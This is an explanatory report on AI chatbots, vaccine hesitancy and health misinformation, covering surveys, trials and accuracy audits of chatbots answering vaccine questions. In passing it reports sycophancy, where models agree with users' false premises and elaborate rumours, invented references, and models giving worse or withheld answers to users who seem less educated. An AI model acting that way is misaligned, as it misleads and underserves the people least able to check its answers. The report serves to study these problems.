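# AI Chatbots, Vaccine Hesitancy and Misinformation in Low-Literacy Communities

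## Vaccine hesitancy, health literacy and how chatbots answer

AI chatbots are programs that reply to typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. People increasingly ask them about health, including whether to vaccinate themselves or their children. Some already doubt vaccines, and others have heard a rumour and have nobody nearby to ask. The second situation is common in low-literacy communities, where many adults have limited reading skills, limited health literacy (the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information) or both.

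### From question to answer

A mother whose one-year-old is due for the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might hear that it causes autism and ask ChatGPT whether that is true. The correct answer is no. Large studies in several countries have found no link, and in 2010 the medical journal *The Lancet* retracted the 1998 paper that started the claim.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text. It learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in passages from websites, books, journals and forums, and adjusting its internal numbers when it predicts badly. The passages about MMR and autism include the studies as well as a quarter-century of campaigning and personal testimony. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. To answer the mother's question, the model calculates how likely each possible next word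 is, given her question and what it has written so far, picks one, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

The program does not look up a stored answer at any point in this process. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that, as a result, the same health question can produce different answers on different occasions, the quality of the answer depends on the training text, and the reader cannot trace a sentence back to an author. A model trained last year also contains no information about this month's outbreak.

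Many chatbots now use retrieval, which means they look up documents when someone asks a question and base the answer on them. The software turns a mother's question into a search, fetches a few passages from the web or a fixed collection, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model still composes the answer word by word, but it can draw on recent material and link to it. Retrieval shifts some of the risk of error to other steps. The search may fetch a poor page, the model may misstate a good one, or the page itself may change, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) page on autism and vaccines did in November 2025.

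The mother's wording is also part of the input. She might ask "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" or "Why do doctors hide the link between MMR and autism?", and the second question assumes the link exists. She might instead write that her nephew stopped talking after his injection and ask whether to wait until her son is two, without mentioning autism. A printed leaflet gives every reader the same text, but a chatbot's user has to supply the context and think of the right question. Zhou and colleagues count this difference among the distinctive traits of these systems.

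Wording matters even more because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. One likely cause is the rating stage of training, since people tend to score agreeable answers highly. Models also invent content, which engineers usually call hallucination, for a different reason. A model that produces likely sequences of words can produce a plausible reference, with authors and a journal, to a study that doesn't exist. According to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026 identified more than 4,000 such fabricated references across nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, or about one for every 600 papers. The letter covered researchers' manuscripts, not replies to parents, but a chatbot that searches the literature can come across those papers.

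### Three kinds of chatbot

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Meta AI are general-purpose chatbots, designed to assist with any subject. Most accuracy audits test products like these because they are the ones the public uses.

A health ministry or research team may prefer to build a chatbot only for vaccine questions. Such a chatbot usually answers from approved material, often by retrieving it from a closed set of documents. Many of the trials that measure effects on people use this kind of chatbot, so their good results are weak evidence about what ChatGPT does for a mother at home. Errors in ChatGPT are equally weak evidence against a ministry's tool.

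A scripted chatbot chooses among answers that people wrote in advance. It cannot invent a new claim, but its writers can make mistakes, and it has little to offer when a user raises something they did not foresee. The Center for Global Development's *The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?* describes a scripted chatbot that was also purpose-built, meaning it was designed for a particular use. Two researchers ran it on Facebook for people in Kenya and Nigeria who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. They first tested several replies to each common concern and used the results to choose the best one. They then compared the finished chatbot with another that delivered fixed messages in the style of a public service announcement.

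### What vaccine hesitancy means

Vaccine hesitancy means delaying, refusing or being unsure about an available vaccine. This wording draws on two official definitions. *Vaccine hesitancy* (2015), from an expert group advising the World Health Organization (WHO), defined it as a behaviour, delaying or refusing vaccination although services are available. WHO's *Understanding the behavioural and social drivers of vaccine uptake* (2022) redefined it as a state of mind, being conflicted about vaccination or opposed to it. The newer definition separates what people intend from what they do. A mother may intend to vaccinate her child but never reach the clinic, while another may have serious doubts and vaccinate anyway. Researchers therefore distinguish intention (saying one will vaccinate) from uptake (being vaccinated).

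The 2015 group summarised the causes of hesitancy as complacency, convenience and confidence. WHO's later framework covers low uptake more broadly. It starts with what people think and feel: how dangerous they believe the disease is, whether they believe the vaccine is safe and effective, and whether they trust the people who provide it. It also includes the influence of families, religious leaders and health workers, who may encourage or discourage vaccination. The last group of factors is practical and includes supply, cost, distance, and whether clinic staff treat people with respect.

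A chatbot can address fears about vaccine safety, but it cannot pay a bus fare or restock a clinic, and low vaccination rates alone do not show which problem a community has. For example, the share of the world's infants who received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell from 86% in 2019 to 83% in 2020, leaving 22.7 million children without all three. WHO linked the fall to disruption of services during the pandemic, which persuasion could not have fixed.

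### False claims and misleading ones

Health misinformation is a health claim that is false or misleading by the best available evidence, whatever the speaker's intent. "The MMR vaccine causes autism" is false, and a fact-checker can label it that way. Misleading claims are harder to catch because they may be literally true.

Suppose measles reaches a school of 1,000 children, 950 of them vaccinated. It infects 45 of the 50 unvaccinated children and 48 of the vaccinated ones. Someone could truthfully say that most of the sick children (48 of 93) were vaccinated. But 90% of the unvaccinated children caught measles, compared with about 5% of the vaccinated children. Leaving out the size of each group misleads listeners about how well the vaccine works.

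Chatbot answers can go wrong in the same way. Zhou and colleagues held focus groups on vaccines, opioid addiction and partner violence, in which ten public health professionals and ten members of the public examined answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. The researchers identified nine types of low-quality information. One was outright misinformation, and the others included omission of critical details, exaggeration, oversimplification, outdated conclusions and wrong priorities. Participants pointed out that chatbots often answer in lists, and that readers assume the first item is the most important even when the order means nothing. An answer to the mother that began with six side effects and mentioned the dangers of measles only in the last line could pass a fact-check and still frighten her. A study of twenty people cannot show how often these problems occur, but it does show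 that an audit can miss them if it marks answers only true or false.

Firm belief in vaccine myths is less common than uncertainty. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, finds that for most of the false health claims it polls on, at least half of adults answer "probably true" or "probably false". Edelman (2026), a communications firm, asked people in 13 countries whether vaccines are used for population control, with the options true, false and "I don't know". A quarter answered "true". The figure was 42% in South Africa, 38% in India and Indonesia, and 37% in Mexico, compared with 19% in the United States and 16% in Britain. Among people who believed three or more of Edelman's six contested health claims, 46% had let an AI platform influence a health decision, compared with 13% of those who believed none. KFF also finds an association in the United States between belief in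 vaccine myths and frequent use of AI for health. Neither survey can establish whether chatbot use contributed to these beliefs or people who already held them were more likely to use chatbots.

### Health literacy, reading and access

Health literacy overlaps with reading ability but is not the same thing. Someone who reads a newspaper every day may not know what a risk of one in ten thousand means for a grandchild, while a market trader who cannot read may know exactly which vaccines are due and which nurse to ask. Language and phone access are separate issues. A fluent reader of Hausa gets little from an answer in English, and some people with phones have no internet. *From beans to cholera how AI is providing information in developing countries* (Foster-Collins, 2024) described a pilot in Zambia and Nigeria in which callers without internet asked an AI system questions over ordinary phones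 and received answers in local languages. Such a service removes the need to read or be online, but callers still have to judge the answers.

Researchers measure health literacy mainly with tests and self-rating questionnaires. The Newest Vital Sign, a test, asks people six questions about the nutrition label from a tub of ice cream. The eHealth Literacy Scale, a questionnaire, asks people to rate themselves on eight statements about finding and using health information online. Self-ratings are cheap to collect, but they capture confidence along with skill, and the two can differ. In a May 2026 poll that did not test people's ability to judge AI answers, KFF (2026) found that 69% of Americans who use AI for health at least monthly felt confident that they could tell whether health information from AI was true, compared with 51% of everyone else.

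*Digital health literacy higher in lower-income countries, 30-country survey finds* (2026), from the City University of New York's public health school (CUNY SPH), describes an online survey of 31,000 adults that found digital health literacy highest in low- and middle-income countries and lowest in rich ones. In a country where many people are offline, an online sample leaves out those with the fewest digital skills, and weighting by age, gender, education and region only partly corrects for that. If respondents also rated their own ability, as is usual in surveys of this kind, the ranking may reflect confidence as much as skill. The result is not evidence that people in low-literacy communities can easily check what a chatbot tells them.

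### Why a rumour can be hard to check

A person can check a rumour about a vaccine by seeing who published it, comparing it with another source, or asking someone with training. The first two usually require reading, and a chatbot without retrieval names no source to follow up. Asking someone with training requires a clinician who has time to talk. The Center for Global Development calls the shortage of such time a bottleneck of "conversation capacity" even in the United States, where visits are short and parents take their remaining questions to group chats and social media.

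Saad and Yudkin (2026), in *Access before literacy*, argue that most writing about AI and health assumes a user who could see a doctor instead. How much a chatbot helps that user depends on their skill at questioning it. For someone whose nearest clinic is too far away or too expensive, the only alternative is no guidance, so even an imperfect answer may be an improvement. But that person also has no second opinion to catch a mistake. Saad and Yudkin conclude that training these users is not enough and that the tool itself must be made safe through plain language, voice options, clear signs of uncertainty and directions to any care available nearby.

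Their case is more an argument than a finding, and they acknowledge that little evidence exists to test it. They cite a review of 27 studies of people seeking health information from generative AI. Eight came from the United States and only one from Africa, a survey of Nigerian university students recruited online.

### How many people ask, and why

About a third of American adults now ask AI about health. In a February and March poll, KFF (2026) found that 32% had done so in the past year, while 80% had asked a health professional and 68% had used a search engine. Regular use is rising. In May, 29% told KFF that they ask AI about health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center in June and found that 34% ever use chatbots for at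 least one of eight health purposes.

Users in KFF's survey most often turned to AI for speed, with 65% naming quick information or support as a major reason. Another 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable asking in private. Cost was a major reason for 19% of users, and for 32% of those with household incomes under $40,000. Avoiding judgement is another motive, and it may matter to a parent who expects a scolding. Among Edelman's respondents who use AI to manage their health, 38% said "non-judgemental" described the AI better than their clinicians, while 20% said the reverse. About four in ten of those who asked AI about their physical health told KFF that they had not followed up with a doctor.

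It is unclear whether less educated people use chatbots for health less. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of college graduates do so, compared with 23% of adults with a high school education or less. KFF found that roughly three in ten people at every level of education do so monthly. The questions differ, so education groups may differ mostly in whether people ever try a chatbot. Samples recruited online can give very misleading estimates of use. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* reported that over 60% of its 574 participants aged 50 and over had asked ChatGPT for medical information, while Pew's figures for chatbots of every kind are 32% for people aged 50 to 64 and 17% for those aged 65 and over.

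More than 40 million people worldwide use ChatGPT for health advice each day, according to figures from its maker, OpenAI, that Dodds reports in *Over 40 million are using ChatGPT for health advice, report finds*. The Center for Global Development cites OpenAI's weekly figure of over 230 million. Like the American polls, both figures cover health questions of every kind, so they don't measure how many people ask about vaccines.

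Figures for low- and middle-income countries are rougher. Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of 16 countries, including India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. On average, 35% said they use AI to manage their health, with national figures ranging from 19% to 65%. CUNY SPH asked about willingness rather than use, and more than 75% of respondents in India, Pakistan and Indonesia said they would be likely to accept health information generated by AI, compared with fewer than half in Britain, France and Japan. In May 2024, *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance* gathered 12,886 responses from 21 Arab countries and found that 26.4% of respondents used chatbots for this purpose, but the median respondent was 24 and 73% had been to university.

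All three surveys reached only people who were online. In Zambia, by Foster-Collins's figure for 2024, that was one person in three.

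## Four views of what chatbots do to vaccine beliefs

Researchers and officials disagree about what happens when people bring their vaccine doubts to a chatbot. Some expect chatbots to correct more myths than clinicians could, while others expect them to spread the myths. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania find chatbots persuasive but no better than a government web page. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., welcomes AI as a way for patients to check what experts tell them.

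### Correcting misinformation at scale

The Center for Global Development made its argument about "conversation capacity" after the CDC moved several childhood vaccines from a universal recommendation to "shared clinical decision-making", in which parents and clinicians decide together. A universal recommendation gives busy families clear guidance. When that guidance becomes less clear, parents have more questions, but clinicians have no more time to answer them. The doubts may also spread abroad, because other countries use US guidance as a reference. The Center wants chatbots to answer common questions before the visit. The writer used AI to prepare for a daughter's six-month appointment and arrived with one question for the paediatrician.

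Zhiyuan Hou of Fudan University in Shanghai, Leesa Lin and Heidi Larson of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), and their colleagues have tried the idea in practice. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports their test of a purpose-built chatbot on parents of girls aged 12 to 15 in Shanghai and Anhui Province. Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and causes almost all cervical cancer. The researchers say conservative norms make it hard to discuss openly. Their chatbot retrieved its answers from a database, checked by public health experts, that included common rumours and corrections to them. Parents could consult a formal "expert", which gave references, or a warmer "nurse".

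In two weeks, 1,051 parents asked the chatbot 16,950 questions, most often about safety and side effects. A nurse spending one minute on each would have needed more than 280 hours. But about half the parents offered the chatbot went on to consult a health professional about the vaccine, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who received only the usual local promotion. So a clinic that introduces such a tool may need more staff time, at least at first.

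Supporters also value chatbots' ability to tailor messages. In *Generative artificial intelligence can have a role in combating vaccine hesitancy*, Larson and Lin argue that AI could help build trust in vaccines if health services use it responsibly. They think language models can detect public concerns and adapt messages to particular groups, as Finnegan (2025) explains in *Vaccine information*. Lin also supports chatbots on grounds of equity, saying in LSHTM's *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake* that her team designed its chatbot "to reach those too often overlooked". About 38% of the parents in the trial had no more than a junior middle school education. However, the researchers excluded anyone whose sight or reading difficulties would have prevented them from taking part, so the trial provides little evidence about people who cannot read.

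Supporters acknowledge limits to what chatbots can do and to the evidence for them. Hou and colleagues found more vaccinations and bookings among parents offered the chatbot, but no greater gain in willingness to vaccinate or confidence in the vaccine. They suggest that two weeks is too short to change deeply held beliefs, and acknowledge that their regular reminders to use the chatbot may themselves have raised interest in the vaccine. Families had to pay for the vaccine, and the most sought-after version was scarce and cost $183 a dose. The team told LSHTM that cost, waiting times and uneven access often influence behaviour more than hesitancy does. The Center for Global Development acknowledges that its study in Kenya and Nigeria measured intentions, not uptake. It adds that AI cannot repair a breakdown in trust and that careless use could amplify misinformation.

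### Amplifying misinformation and failing vulnerable users

Researchers who audited five chatbots for a 2026 study in the journal *BMJ Open* worry mainly that continued use without public education and oversight could amplify misinformation. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek questions on five health topics. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports that they judged half the answers problematic, meaning that the answers could plausibly lead a layperson towards harm or an ineffective treatment.

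The researchers first blame the training text, which includes forums and social media. Its scientific content comes mostly from freely available papers, which make up only 30–50% of published studies. The way the chatbots present their answers makes the problem worse. They answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two of 250 questions. Their references were often incomplete or invented, and their prose was at a college graduate's reading level. A reader with limited health literacy would therefore have few clues that an answer was wrong. The researchers also say that chatbots do not reason or weigh evidence and do not consult live data by default. That explanation is dated, because since the tests in February 2025 retrieval has become common and newer models work through a problem before answering.

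A chatbot can also make a rumour more convincing. *Generative AI and health misinformation* argues that models often supply reasons for a false claim as well as repeating it. For example, a woman may have heard only that a vaccine causes infertility. A model that goes along with the rumour can add a biological mechanism, technical vocabulary and a moral appeal about protecting her daughters, all of which make the story easier to believe and remember.

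*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) argues that chatbots make more errors with the people least able to spot them. The researchers found that three models answered less accurately when a short biography described the user as less educated or less fluent in English. They suspect that this is partly due to the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that match what they already believe, and a model may learn to give such answers to people who seem similar to them. Models may also learn to withhold information from people who seem likely to misunderstand it. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them. Chatbots that remember users could carry cues about education and fluency from one conversation to the next.

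Cost and language could widen the gap. Marco Dettori of Sassari University told Finnegan that the best models are often available only to paying customers, and Hang Lu of the University of Michigan said some work only in English. The computer scientist Marcos Fernández-Pichel was more hopeful. In his team's tests, smaller, free models given live search results matched or beat the most advanced systems.

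This warning has limits too. The audit's researchers told BMJ that they worded questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, which may have exaggerated the problem. They also said that the products change quickly. The chatbots did better on vaccines and cancer than on the other three topics. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies may have exaggerated stereotypes, that users do not normally introduce themselves this way, and that they tested only English. Neither team measured whether anyone came to believe a false claim.

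### Persuasive, but no better than existing materials

Sharath Chandra Guntuku and Neil Sehgal, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, accept that chatbots can persuade, but they object that researchers often test them against weak alternatives. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," Guntuku says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026). Health agencies already publish vaccine information, so an agency deciding whether to pay for a chatbot needs to know what it would add to that information.

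In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) had some parents read government HPV pages and others talk with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each for at least three minutes. The researchers told the model to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for holding back, which gave it an advantage over any leaflet. The conversations immediately raised parents' intentions to vaccinate, but no more than the pages did, and after 45 days only the pages still had an effect.

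The Pennsylvania team sees the same weakness in the Chinese trial. Parents in that trial had access to a chatbot for two weeks, while the comparison group received only the usual local promotion. A good leaflet sent with the same reminders might have worked as well. But three minutes with a chatbot is also a poor guide to the effect of two weeks of access, and Sehgal and colleagues give this difference as one possible reason for their smaller effects.

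The researchers concede that their design may have made the written pages look more effective than they would be in practice. Sehgal doubts that every hesitant parent would spend three minutes on a CDC page, and parents chose to stay about 70 seconds longer with one version of the chatbot than with the pages. The sample is a bigger problem for applying the results to low-literacy communities. Participants were recruited online, most were fairly familiar with AI, and only ten of the 1,297 had not finished high school. The pages required roughly a sixth- to ninth-grade reading level, so they are not a realistic alternative to a voice chatbot for people who cannot read them.

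Guntuku now wants researchers to ask when AI adds value, "for whom and under what conditions". His team is extending its work to Nigeria, where Sehgal wants to learn about local concerns, language and trust instead of just translating a prompt. The team also hopes to test chatbots that book appointments and send reminders, because persuasion alone did not increase reported vaccination.

### Freeing patients from deference to experts

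Kennedy cares more about who decides what is true than about whether chatbots persuade people to vaccinate. On 29 September 2026, he told a summit of his "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) movement that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them "fact check their own medical advice", as Perrone (2026) reports in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*. He added that public officials who say "Trust the experts" would never again be able to dominate Americans.

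Kennedy's argument starts with the same shortage of time that worries the Center for Global Development. In a passage quoted in Defend Public Health's critical commentary *Whopper of the Week* (2026), he describes a patient with a thousand-page medical record and six minutes with a doctor. He says the doctor cannot read the record but AI can, and that its second opinion will be "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

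This appeals to people who feel dismissed. A mother who asks why her baby had a fever after an injection may hear only that it is normal. A chatbot will explain the immune response and patiently answer her follow-up questions. Telling her to "trust the experts" gives her no reasons to examine, and wanting reasons does not make her opposed to vaccines. Emily Hilliard, the spokesperson for Kennedy's department, described a milder version of his idea to Perrone, saying that AI would help people compare their health data with the evidence and "make better decisions with their doctors".

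Research gives Kennedy some support. Perrone notes several recent studies in which AI working alone outperformed doctors on critical decisions. But the AI in those studies generally worked from detailed written cases. Real patients often leave out important information, and chatbots often give them a mix of good and bad advice.

Kennedy's speech conflicts with the evidence on vaccines. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder reports him saying that if someone claims a vaccine prevents infection and transmission, or that you need it to protect your grandmother, AI may reply that "it actually doesn't do that". That reply is wrong about vaccines in general. Two doses of measles vaccine are about 97% effective at preventing the disease, and a child who does not catch measles cannot pass it to a grandmother. The reply has some basis for COVID-19, because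 the vaccines' protection against infection was partial and faded within months, though vaccination did reduce transmission for a time.

Another view is that chatbots reinforce medical expertise rather than undermine it. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel told Perrone that chatbots draw on the medical literature, so "what you're actually getting is medical expertise". Finnegan reports that when researchers asked GPT-4 about the link between vaccines and autism that Kennedy has long promoted, the model replied that no credible scientific evidence supports the claim. Robert Wachter, a physician and expert on medical technology, welcomes wider access to information but expects AI mostly to reinforce professional advice.

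Whether that expectation holds depends on the chatbot and its sources. The White House launched its own chatbot, America.gov, on the day of the speech. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, so someone who used it to avoid official advice would still be getting official advice.

Commercial chatbots also raise a concern about independence. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the summit's sponsors, who paid up to $300,000. Robert Malone, a vaccine researcher who has questioned the safety of mRNA vaccines and served on a federal panel under Kennedy, called the arrangement "classic pay-to-play". Glenn Cohen, a bioethics expert at Harvard Law School, told Perrone he was surprised that someone so suspicious of food companies did not see that AI companies' incentives might also diverge from the public good. Defend Public Health objects that information is only part of care and that patients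 also need a clinician who knows them.

### How chatbots can both correct and misinform

The claims that chatbots correct vaccine misinformation and that they amplify it can both be true, because the evidence for each often comes from different systems and users.

| Work | Chatbot | Who asked | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Purpose-built, using GPT-4 and checked material | Parents with their own questions | Vaccinations and bookings, consultations, attitudes and knowledge |
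| Audit described by BMJ | Five general-purpose chatbots | Researchers trying to draw out errors | Quality of answers |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 | Researchers posing as users with invented biographies | Correct, wrong and refused answers |

Both the hopeful trial and the worrying experiment used GPT-4, so the choice of model alone cannot explain the difference. *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure* argues that the same ability lets a chatbot give fluent, personal guidance and produce plausible falsehoods. Much depends on which documents the model receives, what its developers tell it to do and how the user asks. A parent in Anhui could learn from a chatbot that draws on checked answers, while a parent elsewhere could ask a general-purpose chatbot why doctors hide vaccine injuries and receive a polished explanation of a cover-up.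 None of these studies measured how often either happens.

### Questions on which the views part

- How accurate are chatbots on vaccines? The audit's researchers emphasise the errors. Matthew Koh's team in Singapore, whose work Finnegan describes, put 15 common vaccine questions to ChatGPT and found that most answers matched the standard of professional guidance.
- Whose authority should a chatbot follow? Hou and colleagues built theirs on material from China's health authorities. Kennedy wants patients to be able to challenge official experts, although he now leads the US health department.
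- Does a question that assumes a rumour is true lead to a correction or an elaboration? Those who hope to correct misinformation at scale need chatbots to resist the false premise. Those who fear amplification expect them to build on it.
- Does it matter who is asking? Lin's team set out to reach overlooked families, but Poole-Dayan and her colleagues expect people with less education or weaker English to get worse answers.
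- Do changes in belief lead to vaccination? The trials by Hou and colleagues and Sehgal and colleagues suggest that either can change without the other.

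## How accurate chatbots are on vaccine questions

Chatbots answer most factual questions about vaccines correctly and do especially well on familiar myths, such as the claim that MMR causes autism. They make more mistakes on practical details, such as how many doses a teenager needs or who should avoid a particular vaccine. Scores in published tests range from about 78% to 98%, partly because researchers ask different kinds of questions and judge the answers by different standards.

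### The BMJ Open audit

The *BMJ Open* audit's finding that half of the answers were problematic covers five subjects, not just vaccines. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute in California and colleagues asked each of the five chatbots ten questions on each subject: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject graded the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, for a total of 49.6%.

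*Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026), an epocrates summary for clinicians, reports that the study found problems in 22% of answers on vaccines (11 of 50) and 26% of those on cancer. Together, these two subjects produced only 24 of the 124 problematic answers, while about two-thirds of the answers on the other three subjects were problematic. With only 50 answers on vaccines, the usual margin of error around 22% runs from roughly 13% to 35%, and the real uncertainty is larger because all five chatbots answered the same ten questions.

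Across the five subjects, the experts rated 32% of answers to open questions highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed questions. Closed questions had a set answer that matched the scientific consensus, while open ones usually asked for a list. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science at the University of Tübingen, points out in ScienceAlert that most of the health questions people ask are open.

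The audit's deliberately leading questions included one about how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026). Neutral wording would probably have produced fewer errors, but Eickhoff notes that ordinary users don't word their questions carefully either, and that most use the free versions, which the researchers tested. The 22% is therefore a rough estimate of how often those five products mishandled leading vaccine questions in early 2025, and is probably too high for neutrally worded ones.

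Grok gave more problematic answers than any other chatbot, 29 of 50 across all subjects, compared with 26 for ChatGPT and 25 for Meta AI. BMJ describes all 29 as highly problematic, but in Eickhoff's account the figure combines both grades of problematic answer, which fits the overall totals better. The researchers found no significant difference in overall answer quality among the five chatbots.

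### A benchmark of 1,886 questions

*Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, which covered only vaccines. The researchers gave 13 models 1,886 multiple-choice questions on 14 vaccines, with 1,340 in English, 296 in Chinese and 250 in Spanish. They drew the questions from health authorities and journal articles and checked the correct answers against those sources. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A program extracted each model's choice and compared it with the answer key, and a public health professional audited the extracted choices. One of the researchers, Leesa Lin, also worked on the HPV chatbot trial in China.

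The researchers tested seven models in October 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested six more in July 2025, including GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3. Overall scores ranged from 77.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 90.3% for GPT-4o.

The models scored highest on influenza (90.5%), hepatitis A (89.5%) and HPV (88.4%). They scored about 85% on MMR, COVID-19, polio and hepatitis B. They scored lowest on dengue (76.4%), pneumococcal disease (77.7%) and respiratory syncytial virus, or RSV (80.6%), which can cause dangerous lung infections in babies. The researchers think models do better on widely discussed vaccines because the training text contains more about them. The paper also gives a second set of figures for several vaccines, including 67.4% for RSV, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

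Models answered 93.0% of questions about misconceptions correctly, which is encouraging for someone who wants to check a rumour. They did worse on questions about dosing and recommendations, which made up 42% of the total, answering 82.5% correctly. Myths have well-known rebuttals that hold for nearly everyone, whereas the answer to a dosing question may depend on the person's age, earlier injections, pregnancy or immune system.

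The researchers examined 150 incorrect answers. In about half, the model had chosen a broad statement instead of applying a rule specific to that vaccine. Another third involved the interval between doses (19 answers), contraindications, which are reasons not to give someone a vaccine (15), or age limits (14). In one case, a model recommended two doses for people aged 15 and over who needed three. In another, it did not treat pregnancy as a reason to withhold a live vaccine, which contains a weakened form of the germ. People who already want the vaccine are the most likely to act on such mistakes. For example, a teenager could stop one dose short, believing the course was complete.

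Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. But the order of the languages changed depending on whether the researchers gave the chatbots the question alone, with worked examples, or with an instruction to reason step by step.

| Instruction to the model | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 85.0% | 90.3% | 79.9% |
| With worked examples | 86.9% | 90.2% | 81.8% |
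| Reason step by step | 86.1% | 70.6% | 78.2% |

When given only the question, which is closest to what a member of the public would type, the models did better in Spanish than in English. Chen and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning gives a model more chances to apply the wrong rule. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the score fell by 20 points in Spanish and hardly changed in English.

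The three sets also contained different questions, so some sets may have been harder than others. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 100 questions with the same meaning in all three languages, the gaps between languages were small and not statistically significant. This result may not hold for languages with far less text online.

The benchmark has no human comparison, so it is unclear whether 86% is better or worse than the advice a parent would get from a busy nurse or a neighbour. The researchers recommend giving the same questions to vaccine experts and members of the public.

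### Tests of myths and of newer models

Researchers have found chatbots good at rebutting vaccine myths since 2023, when *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Raters thought the answers were mostly accurate and easy to follow, but they found serious errors in what GPT-4 wrote about interactions between combined vaccines, and they preferred GPT-3.5. Matthew Koh's team in Singapore had similarly good results from ChatGPT on common vaccine questions.

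Later models have been similarly accurate. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 11 myths. The researchers phrased each myth in two ways, one of them as a convinced believer would. All three models rejected the misinformation every time, and medical experts rated the replies highly for scientific accuracy. The researchers stress that these ratings apply only to the text and do not show whether it would change a believer's mind.

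The formal audit with the newest models is *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, by Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) in Warsaw. In March 2026, they tested the free versions of ChatGPT-5.3, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 without logging in. They asked each chatbot 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish from a public health website, starting a new chat for each question. Gemini got 88 right, DeepSeek 87, Copilot 83 and ChatGPT 77.

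Ten of the 25 wrong answers concerned either COVID-19 vaccines for children or Poland's lists of mandatory and recommended vaccines. All four chatbots picked the wrong description of the chickenpox vaccine. ChatGPT and Copilot also wrongly answered a question about the long-term effects of the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines. That error matters more for hesitancy because many rumours concern those effects. Ninety questions are too few to rank the chatbots with confidence, and most pairwise differences were not statistically significant.

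Siebielec and Raciborski also asked two open questions, about where to find vaccine information and about the advantages and disadvantages of universal vaccine mandates. Two reviewers judged the answers correct but too vague to use on their own. The test may have caused some of the vagueness. The researchers told the chatbots to answer in a list of no more than 200 words, but marked the answers against a standard that included links, an explanation of every choice and supporting statistics.

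Two studies of particular diseases also found that chatbots' answers were mostly sound but had some flaws. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* compared ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Docus, a chatbot for medical questions. The researchers found no incorrect information or invented sources, but some links were broken or irrelevant and some answers were incomplete or inconsistent. In the *BMJ Open* audit, by contrast, no chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references in 25 attempts. Those researchers asked for ten scientific references at a time, which is harder than linking to a health agency.

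*Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* tested five chatbots on 20 questions about hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. The researchers found occasional errors about vaccines that could affect safety. The existing vaccines protect against only one of several viruses that cause the disease, so telling parents that "the vaccine prevents it" would mislead them.

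In the most recent test, an informal one in October 2026, staff at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics put a parent's questions about the measles vaccine to ChatGPT. Pennsylvania had had more than 1,000 measles cases that year. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) lists some of the questions, such as whether the vaccine contains toxic ingredients, whether it has killed more people than measles and whether healthy food protects a child. ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination, denied the link with autism, explained the purpose of each ingredient and said no diet protects against measles the way the vaccine does.

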